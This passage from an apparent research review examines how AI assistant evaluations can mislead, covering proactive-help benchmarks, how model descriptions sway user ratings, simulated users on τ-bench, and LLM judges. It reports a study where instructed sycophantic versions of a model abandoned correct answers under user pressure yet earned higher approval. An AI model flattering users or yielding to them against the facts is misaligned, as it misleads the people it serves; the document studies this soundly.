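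Harfi and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric also signals to the model that someone will score its answer, and that the study can't separate this signal from the instruction to be helpful. They tested only one model and one type of trigger, and plan to repeat the study with at least three more models before generalising.

Other results in the same paper are better evidence for a default. The paper sorts 1,079 recovery failures from eight models by what went wrong. In 45%, the assistant repeated or reformatted work it had already delivered, and in another 44% it closed with a pleasantry. Only 4% were suggestions with no basis in the conversation, because the models seldom tried to add anything.

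The stronger models had also shown they could draw this kind of inference. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of emergent triggers and 63.0% of critical ones, which have a stricter passing standard, before falling to 17.0%. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, because the scores of 15 of the 16 models did not clearly fall as more turns passed since the relevant detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception.

A default is therefore the more likely explanation for the stronger models, but it is less convincing for Qwen3-1.7B, which passed 6.5% of critical triggers and probably lacks the ability. Even when a stronger model makes no suggestion, it could have judged one unnecessary or missed the opportunity. Harfi and colleagues could have distinguished these two possibilities by ending the same conversations with a question such as "have I forgotten anything?", which asks for help without saying what to look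 for. A large rise in the pass rate would have supported their claim much better than the raters' preference does.

### GPT-5.5's lead under other judges

GPT-5.4 served as the Planner, the simulated user and the judge, so a closely related model both set and graded GPT-5.5's test. To check whether this affected the scores, Harfi and colleagues had two models from other developers rescore 50 of the conversations. The table shows scores on recovery triggers, which count a partial success as half a pass. The runner-up's score is GPT-5.5's score minus its lead.

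| Judge | GPT-5.5 | Runner-up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.9 | 27.4 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 27.5 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7 | 28.7 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 5.0 |

The runner-up's score barely changed, so nearly all of the shrinkage came from lower marks for GPT-5.5. This would fit GPT-5.4 favouring answers that resemble its own, and Harfi and colleagues treat the smaller leads as the safer estimates. But GPT-5.4 may have correctly given credit for something the other judges missed. Human ratings can't settle this, because only seven of GPT-5.5's answers received enough of them. The human majority agreed with GPT-5.4 on four of the seven.

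GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges, but its five-point lead with Kimi K2.6 as judge amounts to only two or three passes if the 50 conversations contained the usual share of recovery triggers, about 48.

Changing the judge also leaves the rubrics unchanged, including GPT-5.4's criterion that a person loading a hatchback needs a packing list. If GPT-5.5 tends to identify similar needs, it would have an advantage with any judge.

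### When the task says there is a problem to find

A related advantage appeared in PROBE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find a problem hidden in a worker's files and choose the right way to fix it. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and compared sets of test cases generated by different models. GPT-5 was much better at finding the relevant documents in sets written by other OpenAI models. Its search score, out of 1, was 0.95 on cases written by GPT-5-mini and 0.88 on those by GPT-4.1, but 0.56 on those by Claude Sonnet 4. Each set had only 53 cases, and some may have been harder than others.

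In each of PROBE's 1,000 cases, the model receives a worker's profile and about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents, roughly 107,000 tokens in total. A few of the documents reveal a *bottleneck*, a problem that is holding up important work. In one case, several documents together show that a financial adviser needs some data for a report due at Monday's review. The supplier has sent it in a format he can't use, and the IT department hasn't replied in three days to his request to convert it.

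The model has to return:

- the documents that reveal the problem
- a description of the problem
- one action from a list of about 25, such as sending a reminder or escalating the matter to a manager
- the details of that action, such as the recipient and the message

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, had the highest score for the action, 0.40. Pasternak and colleagues describe this as 40% success, but the score is an average that gives half credit for a correct action with some details missing, so the models didn't necessarily solve 40% of cases fully.

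The help is unrequested only in the sense that the fictional adviser has not asked for it. The model's task is to return a problem and an action, which implies that there is a problem to find, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to look. The landlord test would change in the same way if the assistant had to fill in a field labelled "error the tenant has overlooked". In this report's terms, PROBE measures prompted helpfulness. It doesn't measure how often an assistant with access to the same inbox would mention the file format while doing some other job.

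The low scores partly reflect the models' ability, because they still did poorly when explicitly asked to look for a problem. Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of text. When Pasternak and colleagues removed the irrelevant documents and summarised the rest, three people averaged 0.71 for identifying the problem and 0.67 for choosing the action. No model was tested on this shortened version, so the human scores are not comparable with the models' 0.40.

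ProactBench and PROBE therefore point to different reasons for a lack of unrequested help. The stronger models in ProactBench were given a short conversation and mostly didn't try to add anything. Those in PROBE had to try and often failed. An assistant for office work could have both weaknesses, and telling it to look for problems would help only with the first.

Other benchmarks may also reveal their purpose. According to Harfi and colleagues, conversational tests of unrequested help frequently show the model a description of the task, so they test instruction following instead. They give the example of *ProactiveEval*, where the model often sees information about its surroundings that would reveal the goal.

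### Deciding whether to offer help

Tang, Tang and colleagues' *ProAgentBench* (2026) requires the model to decide first whether the user needs help. The benchmark uses more than 500 hours of recorded computer activity from volunteers, mostly students, with a screenshot every second. The recordings contain 28,528 events, and in about a quarter of them the person was using a chatbot.

For each test moment, the model receives the previous five minutes of a person's activity and decides whether the person needs help. The correct answer is yes if the person then turned to a chatbot. The model also predicts what kind of help the person wanted and what they asked. The moments when no help was needed were deliberately similar to the others, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising an idle screen.

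The following table compares the three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the assistant is told | What counts as help | Is restraint ever right? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProactBench (Harfi and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the conversation | A useful addition based on a detail the user has disclosed | No, every scored moment calls for an addition | Best pass rate after a finished task: 37.2% |
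| PROBE (Pasternak and colleagues) | To return a problem and an action | The right action with the right details | No, every case contains a problem | Best score for the action: 0.40 |
| ProAgentBench (Tang and colleagues) | To decide whether help is needed | An offer at a moment when the person turned to a chatbot | Yes, needless offers count as errors | Best accuracy with prompting alone: 64.4% |

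The yes-or-no question is a weaker cue than an order to find a problem, but it still suggests that the user might need something. Most of the models said yes very readily. With a plain prompt, they recognised 81% to 97% of the moments when the person went on to use a chatbot (their *recall*), but only 51% to 61% of their offers came at such a moment (their *precision*).

Those figures look worse next to a trivial strategy. The published results imply that half of the test moments called for help. An assistant that always said yes would therefore have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

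F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An assistant that always says yes, interrupting at every opportunity, would get an F1 of 66.7%. With a plain prompt, the six models got F1 scores between 66.1% and 69.7%, which is hardly better.

Accuracy separates the models a little better. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy, at 64.4%, with a recall of 81.1% and a precision of 60.8%. These figures imply that it offered help at about 52% of the moments when the person did not go on to seek any.

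Asking the models to reason step by step made DeepSeek-V3.2 offer help more often and reduced its accuracy to 61.1%. Tang and colleagues observed that such prompts tended to make models imagine future problems instead of judging what the user needed at the time. However, one small model became far too reluctant to help and recognised only 17.1% of the moments that called for it.

Training helped more than prompting. After Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 741 examples from the recordings, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of artificial examples raised it to only 62.1%. People's actual habits may contain information about timing that a model can't easily invent. But the recorded examples also came from the same group of volunteers as the test, so they would have resembled it more closely.

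### When unrequested help is unwelcome

An unrequested suggestion takes some of the user's attention even when it is correct. The tenant who asked for a grammar check has to read every extra comment to find out whether it matters. A comment about the wrong date is worth that effort, but the tenant might miss it among five comments about the email's tone. Tang and colleagues cite research on office work by Mark and others (2008) and by Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) as evidence that people need extra effort to return to what they were doing after a badly timed interruption. They also warn of *alert fatigue*, in which users who receive too many false alarms start to ignore the assistant or switch it off, and so miss its useful suggestions too.

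Whether an assistant should speak up therefore depends on how often it is right and on how much it costs the user when it is wrong. If *p* is its precision, offering help is worthwhile on average when:

*p* × benefit of a useful offer > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless one

At DeepSeek-V3.2's precision of 60.8%, the offers are worthwhile as long as a needless one does less than about 1.55 times as much harm as a useful one does good. That precision depends on half the test's moments calling for help. In the full recordings, only about a quarter of events involved a chatbot. If the model offered help at the same rates there, its precision would fall to about 34%, and a needless offer would have to do less than about half as much harm as a useful one does good. The actual precision could be higher, because the test left out the many moments in real work when it is obvious that nobody needs help.

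ProactBench contains no moments of this kind. The Planner scores an answer only when it judges that a need is unmet, so an assistant that added a relevant tip to every message would lose no points. A friendly goodbye and a piece of invented advice both score zero. PROBE has the same weakness, and it matters more there because the model chooses an action. A model that wrongly escalates an issue to the worker's manager scores zero for the action, the same as a model that does nothing, although only the escalation causes any trouble.

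Such scoring can penalise good judgment. In the conversation about the art installation, a curt user announced that everything was settled. Someone installing their first exhibition might be grateful for the packing list, but someone who has done it for years might find it patronising and prefer the answer that failed. The rubric treats both users the same because its only criterion is whether the suggestion follows from the conversation.

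Harfi and colleagues also gave the simulated users 24 speaking styles, from chatty to blunt and hostile. Some styles made every model less likely to pass. GPT-5.5's recovery rate varied less with style than those of its strongest competitors, which offered less to the more difficult users. Harfi and colleagues count this consistency in GPT-5.5's favour, but people often give less advice to someone who is short with them, which could be sensible. The difference is also uncertain because there were only about eight conversations per style.

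Their paper isn't entirely consistent about whether users want this help. The introduction cites the rater study as proof that ProactBench rewards something users want and not "nanny-style overreach". Elsewhere, Harfi and colleagues warn that unsolicited initiative can be intrusive, that norms about it differ between cultures, and that developers shouldn't train models to maximise the recovery score without checking for excessive help. The warning is better supported, because the raters read other people's conversations and compared two answers, which is quite different from receiving a checklist after saying you are finished.

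ProAgentBench penalises needless offers, but it also penalises some useful ones, because it counts help as needed only when the person went on to ask a chatbot for it. The tenant who believes that June has 31 days would never ask, so the benchmark would count an assistant's correction as a false alarm. It can also credit unwanted offers, since a person who was about to consult a chatbot may not have wanted an assistant to speak first.

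None of the three benchmarks included feedback from the people receiving the help on whether it was welcome. In the landlord test, an evaluator could get this feedback by showing tenants the extra comments on their own emails and asking which ones they would have wanted. Some emails would need to contain no mistake, so that an assistant could also earn credit for returning the corrected text without extra comments.

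## Do people rate the assistant or what they were told about it?

Tenants who judge an assistant's comments on their own emails already have some idea of how good it will be. They may have read that it is the company's most capable model, or heard a friend complain about it. In experiments, such descriptions have usually changed what people expect of a system and sometimes how they rate it after use, but they have seldom changed the quality of the work people do with it.

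### The same models under different descriptions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) separated a model's reputation from its ability by misleading some participants about which model they were using. The study recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific and assigned each person one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each participant saw a web page with a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Within each family, the three models appeared equally often under each of the three descriptions, so a third of the participants read an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model than the one they had (the *oversold* group), and a third read about a weaker one (the *undersold* group).

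The participants did three tasks with their model, always in the same order. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned strings of letters into funny phrases. They rated the model before and after the tasks on two questionnaires, one about usefulness and ease of use and the other about intelligence. The table gives the average ratings from before the tasks.

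| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate description | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group rated the model 0.25 points higher than the undersold group for usefulness and 0.67 points higher for intelligence. Most of the gap in intelligence came from underselling. Overselling had no detectable effect compared with an accurate description.

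Morabito and colleagues did not correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons. Under a strict correction for the six comparisons between groups, the gap in intelligence ratings would remain significant (p = 0.0009), but the gap in usefulness ratings would not (p = 0.029). They argue that finding the same pattern on both questionnaires protects against false positives, but this protection is only partial because the same people filled in both in the same session.

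The paper's account of the procedure is also inconsistent. It puts the first questionnaires before the web page, but the analysis treats the page as the cause of the first ratings. If the questionnaires came first, the differences in the table could only be due to chance. A wording error seems more likely, since chance would rarely produce such a large gap in the intelligence ratings.

Before people use an assistant, they know little about it beyond its description, so it makes sense for their ratings to follow that description. The description becomes a problem for an evaluator if it still affects ratings after people have seen what the assistant can do.

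### Does the gap survive use?

After the three tasks, the undersold group raised its ratings, the oversold group lowered them, and the accurately informed group lowered them slightly. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the undersold and oversold groups narrowed but did not close, and conclude that users were still rating the description they had been given.

This is their most important claim, and they give little evidence for it. They tabulate the ratings before use and plot the changes, but they don't tabulate each group's final ratings or list a significance test for the remaining gap. Since the gap narrowed, it must have ended below 0.25 points for usefulness and 0.67 for intelligence, but it could have been close to zero.

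Ratings also changed more when the description was further from the truth, even after allowing for which model people had used. The same pattern would appear if the description's influence had vanished completely, so it doesn't show that the influence lasted. Suppose that everyone who uses GPT-4 ends up rating its intelligence at 5.0. Someone who expected GPT-5 might start at 5.5 and come down by 0.5, while someone who expected GPT-3.5 might start at 4.8 and go up by 0.2. The change depends on the description, although both people finish with the same rating.

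The groups also used different models. Two-thirds of the oversold participants had the weakest model in their family and none had the strongest, while for the undersold group it was the other way round. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, it did so despite having worse assistants, and the simple gap would understate the effect of the description. A regression could separate the two influences:

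final rating = constant + *a* × real tier + *b* × described tier

A model's tier is its rank within its family. According to the paper's subtitle, evaluations reflect expectations more than performance, which roughly means that the described tier affected ratings more than the real tier did. The experiment is well designed to estimate both effects, because the real and described tiers varied independently, but Morabito and colleagues report neither.

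### Better models, better work

The quality of participants' work depended on the model they actually used. GPT-5 scored each submission against a rubric, and using a model one tier higher raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in how much the description flattered the model was associated with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

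GPT-5's scores were a rough measure of quality. They correlated at 0.30 with the average of three human raters, but at only 0.17 on the job message and 0.16 on the funny phrases, the two tasks where better models led to better work. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than GPT-5 agreed with them, so part of the problem is that people differ about what is persuasive or funny. Noisy scores can hide a small effect of the description. They are less likely to create a steady rise in scores with the model's real tier, although GPT-5 was itself one of the six models.

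Morabito and colleagues then examined what predicted the change in each person's ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changed for each standard deviation of the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Growth in confidence about doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
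| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The two figures for quality were not significant, but the other four were (p < 0.001). Morabito and colleagues conclude that the experience of using a model, rather than its output, changes people's impressions.

The table covers changes in ratings, not their level, so it doesn't rule out an effect of quality on ratings. Someone who expects an excellent model and gets one may give it top marks both times. The model's quality would have earned the final rating, but the change would be zero. The weak quality score would also make any real relationship harder to detect.

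The strongest predictor, whether the model exceeded expectations, nearly restates the outcome, since people who say it did are likely to rate the model higher than they did at the start. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions used different scales at different times, and that growth in confidence concerns the user's own ability, not the model's. That makes confidence the more informative predictor, but it is still self-reported in the same session, so someone who enjoyed the study might have given higher answers to everything.

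The groups also worked differently, most clearly on the funny phrases. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording, while undersold participants wrote longer messages that built on the model's suggestions. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but the oversold group was more often working with a weak model and may have kept asking because the answers were poor.

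The phrases task was the most open-ended and always came last. As Morabito and colleagues acknowledge, this makes it impossible to tell whether descriptions matter more in open-ended work or whether their influence builds up over a session. The last task was also the freshest in people's minds when they gave their final ratings. Whether the model had met expectations on that task predicted the change in ratings better than whether it had met them on either of the other two.

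### Leaderboards that hide the names

Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, which they say measure the management of expectations at least as much as the models. Their experiment gives little support for this. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known of these leaderboards, visitors type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one before the site reveals the names.

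A web page that praises one model can't influence a vote between two answers if the voter doesn't know which model wrote which. General enthusiasm or scepticism about AI would apply equally to both. The participants in the experiment, by contrast, had a name and a set of scores in mind and rated a single model on its own.

Even when the names are hidden, regular visitors may recognise a model from its habits, such as frequent use of bullet points. Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymity works only if users can't identify the model from its output. Their experiment did not address how often voters manage to do so.

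Their conclusion applies better to ratings from people who can see the assistant's name, such as feedback buttons in an app or a satisfaction survey after a company has told its staff about a new assistant. Leaderboards may also affect such ratings indirectly. The reasoning and creativity scores on the experiment's web page came from LMArena rankings, so a ranking based on anonymous votes can shape what later users expect.

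### Claims of AI support that did not exist

A simpler way to isolate expectations is to tell people they are using an AI when they aren't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, several months before ChatGPT's release. They asked people to unscramble words in a web app. They told one group that the app would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that an AI would adjust it by reading their pulse and facial expressions through the webcam. A control group expected no adjustment. But everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

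People who believed that the app responded to mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. All three groups solved a similar share of the puzzles, at 71% for the story about mistakes, 68% for the webcam story and 71% for the control group.

In a second experiment, each person did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. This time the webcam story raised both expectations and later ratings. On average, people predicted they would solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3, so their forecast was about right with the AI but too low without it.

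Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger benefit from the AI tended to do relatively better with it. They suggest that expectations may affect performance too. But participants had solved a few practice puzzles, so some may have based their expectations on how the practice went.

The analysis covered 255 of 369 participants in the first experiment and 75 of 100 in the second. Many of those left out had failed questions about the descriptions. Excluding them is sensible for studying how a claim affects people who have understood it, but probably overstates the effect on ordinary users, who may skim the product page or never see it.

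In a more recent study, believing that an AI was helping raised people's expectations but not their ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. For one round, the students believed that a predictive AI was correcting and speeding up the cursor. For another, they rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly let an AI adjust the mouse to their heart rate and sweating.

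On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.61 with the plain mouse to 5.57 with the predictive AI and 5.64 with the sensor. The students' speed, error rates and ratings of how demanding the task was hardly differed between rounds. The average usability score was 83 out of 100 for both the plain mouse and the predictive AI, and 73 for the sensor. The difference in usability was significant in one statistical test but not in another that was better suited to the data.

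| Study | What people believed | Expected performance | Ratings after use | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | Puzzles adapt to mistakes | Higher | Higher | No detectable change |
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | AI reads pulse and face | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | AI reads pulse and face | Higher | Higher | No detectable change |
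| von Felten and colleagues | AI improves the mouse | Higher | No detectable change | No detectable change |

### Why expectations sometimes fade

von Felten and colleagues suggest that the students knew computer mice too well for a label to change their judgment. Someone who has used a mouse for years has a good sense of how the cursor should move. People who ask a chatbot for a job application usually have no such standard, since they don't see what a better model would have written. A description might therefore have a longer-lasting effect on ratings of an assistant than on ratings of a mouse, particularly when the task has no clear right answer.

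The studies also asked different questions. Kosch and colleagues asked people to rate their performance before and after the puzzles. The students in the mouse study predicted how they would perform with each version relative to the others, but later rated workload and usability. Someone could believe that an AI had improved their aim without finding the mouse any easier to use. In interviews, many of the students did describe the predictive mouse as smoother or faster.

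The mouse study also had only enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect. It could easily have missed a small one, so it doesn't show that the label had no influence on later ratings.

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) found evidence that a label can affect ratings of a language model. They offered people a choice between two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were actually GPT-4o mini. Some participants also saw energy labels, which gave the three-star version a much better grade. Of these 173 people, 68 chose the three-star version and 105 chose the five-star one.

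People who chose the efficient version reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 compared with 6.00) and rated quality lower (5.00 compared with 5.33). The two groups' prompts did not differ detectably in number or length. Both versions used the same underlying model, so its ability can't explain the gap in ratings. But people chose a version for themselves, and those who care about energy use may also be more critical of AI in general.

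Klesel and Messer report ratings after use, but they did not assign the labels at random. Morabito and colleagues did randomise the descriptions but do not tabulate the final ratings by group. For now, the clearest randomised evidence that a description can affect ratings after use comes from research using word puzzles.

### Expecting more or wanting to please

Corneille and Lush separated two possible explanations for a higher rating after a flattering description: it could reflect a changed impression or politeness towards the researcher. The strongest evidence of politeness comes from face-to-face interviews. In *"Yours is Better!"*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore, asking people to compare two pieces of technology, one of which they believed the interviewer had developed. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's,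 even when the two were identical, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator. They preferred the interviewer's version even after the researchers had made it obviously worse.

A wish to please the interviewer, or at least to avoid giving offence, explains people's continued preference for the worse version better than high expectations do. Believing that the interviewer made something could raise people's expectations of it, especially if they assume that a foreign researcher has access to better technology, but those expectations should weaken when one version is visibly inferior.

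These effects are much larger than the demand effects that Mummolo and Peterson found in anonymous online surveys. The setting may explain much of the difference. It is easy to disappoint a researcher you will never meet, but most people find it awkward to tell a visitor that someone else's work is better. A developer who sits beside a customer and asks for an opinion of "our new assistant" is in much the same position as the interviewers in Bangalore.

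The mouse study may show the same contrast, though only weakly. A supervisor was present and read out the descriptions of the supposed AI, so the students had some reason to be polite. They often favoured the AI versions in interviews, but not in their answers on paper. They may have been kinder in conversation, or they may have had a favourable impression that the questionnaires didn't measure. When the interviewers asked about deception, no student said they had suspected any.

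Varying the product's description and the person asking separately would help distinguish the effect of expectations from that of politeness. In a hypothetical test, tenants compare two identical corrections of the same email. The interviewer tells half of them that one correction came from the newest model, and tells the other half that it came from a model she built herself. If tenants expect the newest model to be better, they should rate its correction higher even on an anonymous form. Politeness should matter most when the interviewer says she built the model, and its effect should fade if tenants know she will never see their answers.

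### Feeling faster

People can misjudge how much an assistant helped them even when they have been told nothing false about it and aren't trying to please anyone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one.

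Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, so a satisfaction survey would have wrongly shown a benefit.

This alone doesn't show a demand effect, because the trial did not vary what the developers thought the researchers wanted. Other factors could explain the developers' estimates. Each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long the other way would have taken. Waiting for a model or checking its code may also be less tiring than writing code, so the time may seem to pass faster. The developers also expected a benefit from the start, as did the outside experts in economics and machine learning who forecast the result. The researchers could have tested for a demand effect by telling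 a random half of the developers that the research team expected AI to slow their work, and comparing the two groups' estimates afterwards.

The slowdown may not apply to current tools. METR ran a follow-up with newer ones and reported in February 2026 that it could not estimate their effect reliably, because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025. The first trial still shows that sincere, experienced users can misjudge whether an assistant speeds them up or slows them down.

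### Approval and accuracy

How an assistant treats users can also raise its ratings, whatever they expected of it. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions.

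They tested the versions in three ways. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. In one study, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, and then rated that version. In another, 198 people each received feedback from one version on two emails they had written, and a different model scored the emails before and after revision.

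The table shows how the other versions' ratings differed from those of the accuracy-first version, in points on a five-point scale. The writing gain is the average improvement on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction | Writing gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
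| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The version that best withstood pressure received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, even though it was instructed to be respectful. All four versions had similar general knowledge, answering between 53% and 54% of questions correctly on a standard test in which nobody argued with them.

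People rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users often, so more sycophancy did not raise approval further. Ratings would therefore barely have distinguished a version that kept 60% of its answers correct under pressure from one that kept 9%.

The participants who gave the ratings were discussing policy questions, which have no agreed right answer, and they never saw the automated test, so their ratings don't establish that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so the low ratings might reflect blunt wording more than disagreement itself.

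The emails are the closest measure of practical help. People who worked with the accuracy-first version added an average of 14.7 words to their drafts, compared with 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic one. But after adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the study found no detectable difference in final quality between any of the versions, so it doesn't show that flattery made the assistant less useful for this task. Both emails were short complaints, one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and many people may have needed little help with them.

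A task with a definite mistake would be more revealing. If the tenant insisted that June has 31 days, a sycophantic assistant might agree and receive a good rating even though the tenant was about to send the wrong date. An assistant that politely disagreed would be more useful. Testing warm and blunt versions of that assistant would show how much approval depends on the disagreement and how much on the tone.

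## Do simulated users and automated judges score assistants too generously?

An evaluator can replace the user and the rater with language models, whose expectations come only from their training and the prompt. In the experiments so far, assistants have usually completed more tasks with simulated users than with people, although the gap varies with the group of people tested. LLM judges have been too generous in some studies and too harsh in others.

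### The same tasks with people and with models

Much of the evidence on simulated users comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A simulated user normally plays the customer, and the agent has to change a flight or return an order without breaking the company's rules. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up as it should.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people from Prolific and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with people covering each task three times. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed the success check in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models produced a higher success rate than people. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower rates, but Zhou and colleagues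 think this was because those models struggled to follow a complicated role.

The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| had three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contained a polite expression such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| changed approach or suggested an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

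Simulated users tended to give more information at the start. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated customers objected less when something went wrong. The evidence for this is weaker because they counted emotional and accusing words over the whole conversation without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini and people both used emotional words in 1.3% of messages.

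### How a cooperative customer helps the assistant

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for his name and postcode, and for the order number if he has it. The person playing him types "Daiki Johnson 80273", has to identify himself again after the look-up fails, and later answers "I am not sure" when the agent asks about the order. GPT-4o, in the same role, gives the name and postcode in a full sentence and says it has forgotten the order number. Once the agent has found the order, GPT-4o confirms the order, the item and the refund method in a single message. It finishes in three messages, while the person needs eight, though some of that difference comes from the failed look-up rather than the person's terseness.

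Simulated users can raise an assistant's score by including details that real people leave out. In the restaurant-booking example, a person writes "can you get us a table on Friday at 7?" without giving the number of diners. A simulated user has the number in its instructions and writes "Please book a table for six on Friday at 7." An assistant that never asks for missing details would get the second booking right but would have to guess the number of diners for the first.

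Suppose an assistant always books the right table if it knows the number of diners, and never does otherwise. Its success rate is then:

success = share of users who give the number + share who don't × rate of asking when it is missing

Earlier, assistant A asked for a missing number in 60% of bookings and assistant B in 20%. If every user leaves the number out, those are also their success rates. If simulated users give the number in 80% of bookings, A succeeds in 92% and B in 84%. The cooperative users raise B's score by 64 points and A's by 32, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 8. A still comes first, but a small penalty for its unnecessary questions could reverse the order.

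Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents, and this mechanism would explain it. However, they did not show that cooperativeness caused the higher success rates. They compared those rates using a measure called calibration error, which groups the tasks by difficulty:

calibration error = average over the groups of |success with simulated users − success with people|

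The average gives more weight to groups with more tasks. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its messages became less polite and put less information up front, as intended, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote quite unlike a person, but its error was only 8.1 points, about as much as separate groups of people differed from one another. A simulated user can therefore give a fairly accurate success rate without sounding human, and making it more lifelike in some ways can make that rate less accurate.

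### Too generous compared with whom?

An agent's score can depend heavily on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who updated the simulated user between testing two agents could mistake those nine points for an improvement in the agent. Each figure is an average of three runs, which typically varied by about three points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Seshadri and colleagues also note that Sonnet 4.5 may have been trained on the benchmark.

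They ran every task five times with a simulated user and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for those tasks. The selection made the average success rate with simulated users 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which suggests that results with simulated users are modestly generous.

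That average combines groups with different success rates. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly as often as with simulated users. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time. For participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the rates were between 43.5% and 46.2%. A company that tests with simulated users could therefore forecast success accurately for one group of customers but overestimate it for another.

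The agent also did worse on some tasks with simulated users than with people. With Americans, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed all five times with simulated users, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder and moderate ones easier. Part of this pattern would appear even if people and simulated users behaved identically, because the agent would fail some tasks all five times through bad luck. Five more runs with the same simulated user would show how much of the difference is luck.

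Human participants are also an imperfect standard of comparison. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors were probably misunderstandings that real customers would also cause. But a real customer with two items to return is less likely to forget one than someone paid to play a customer from an instruction sheet.

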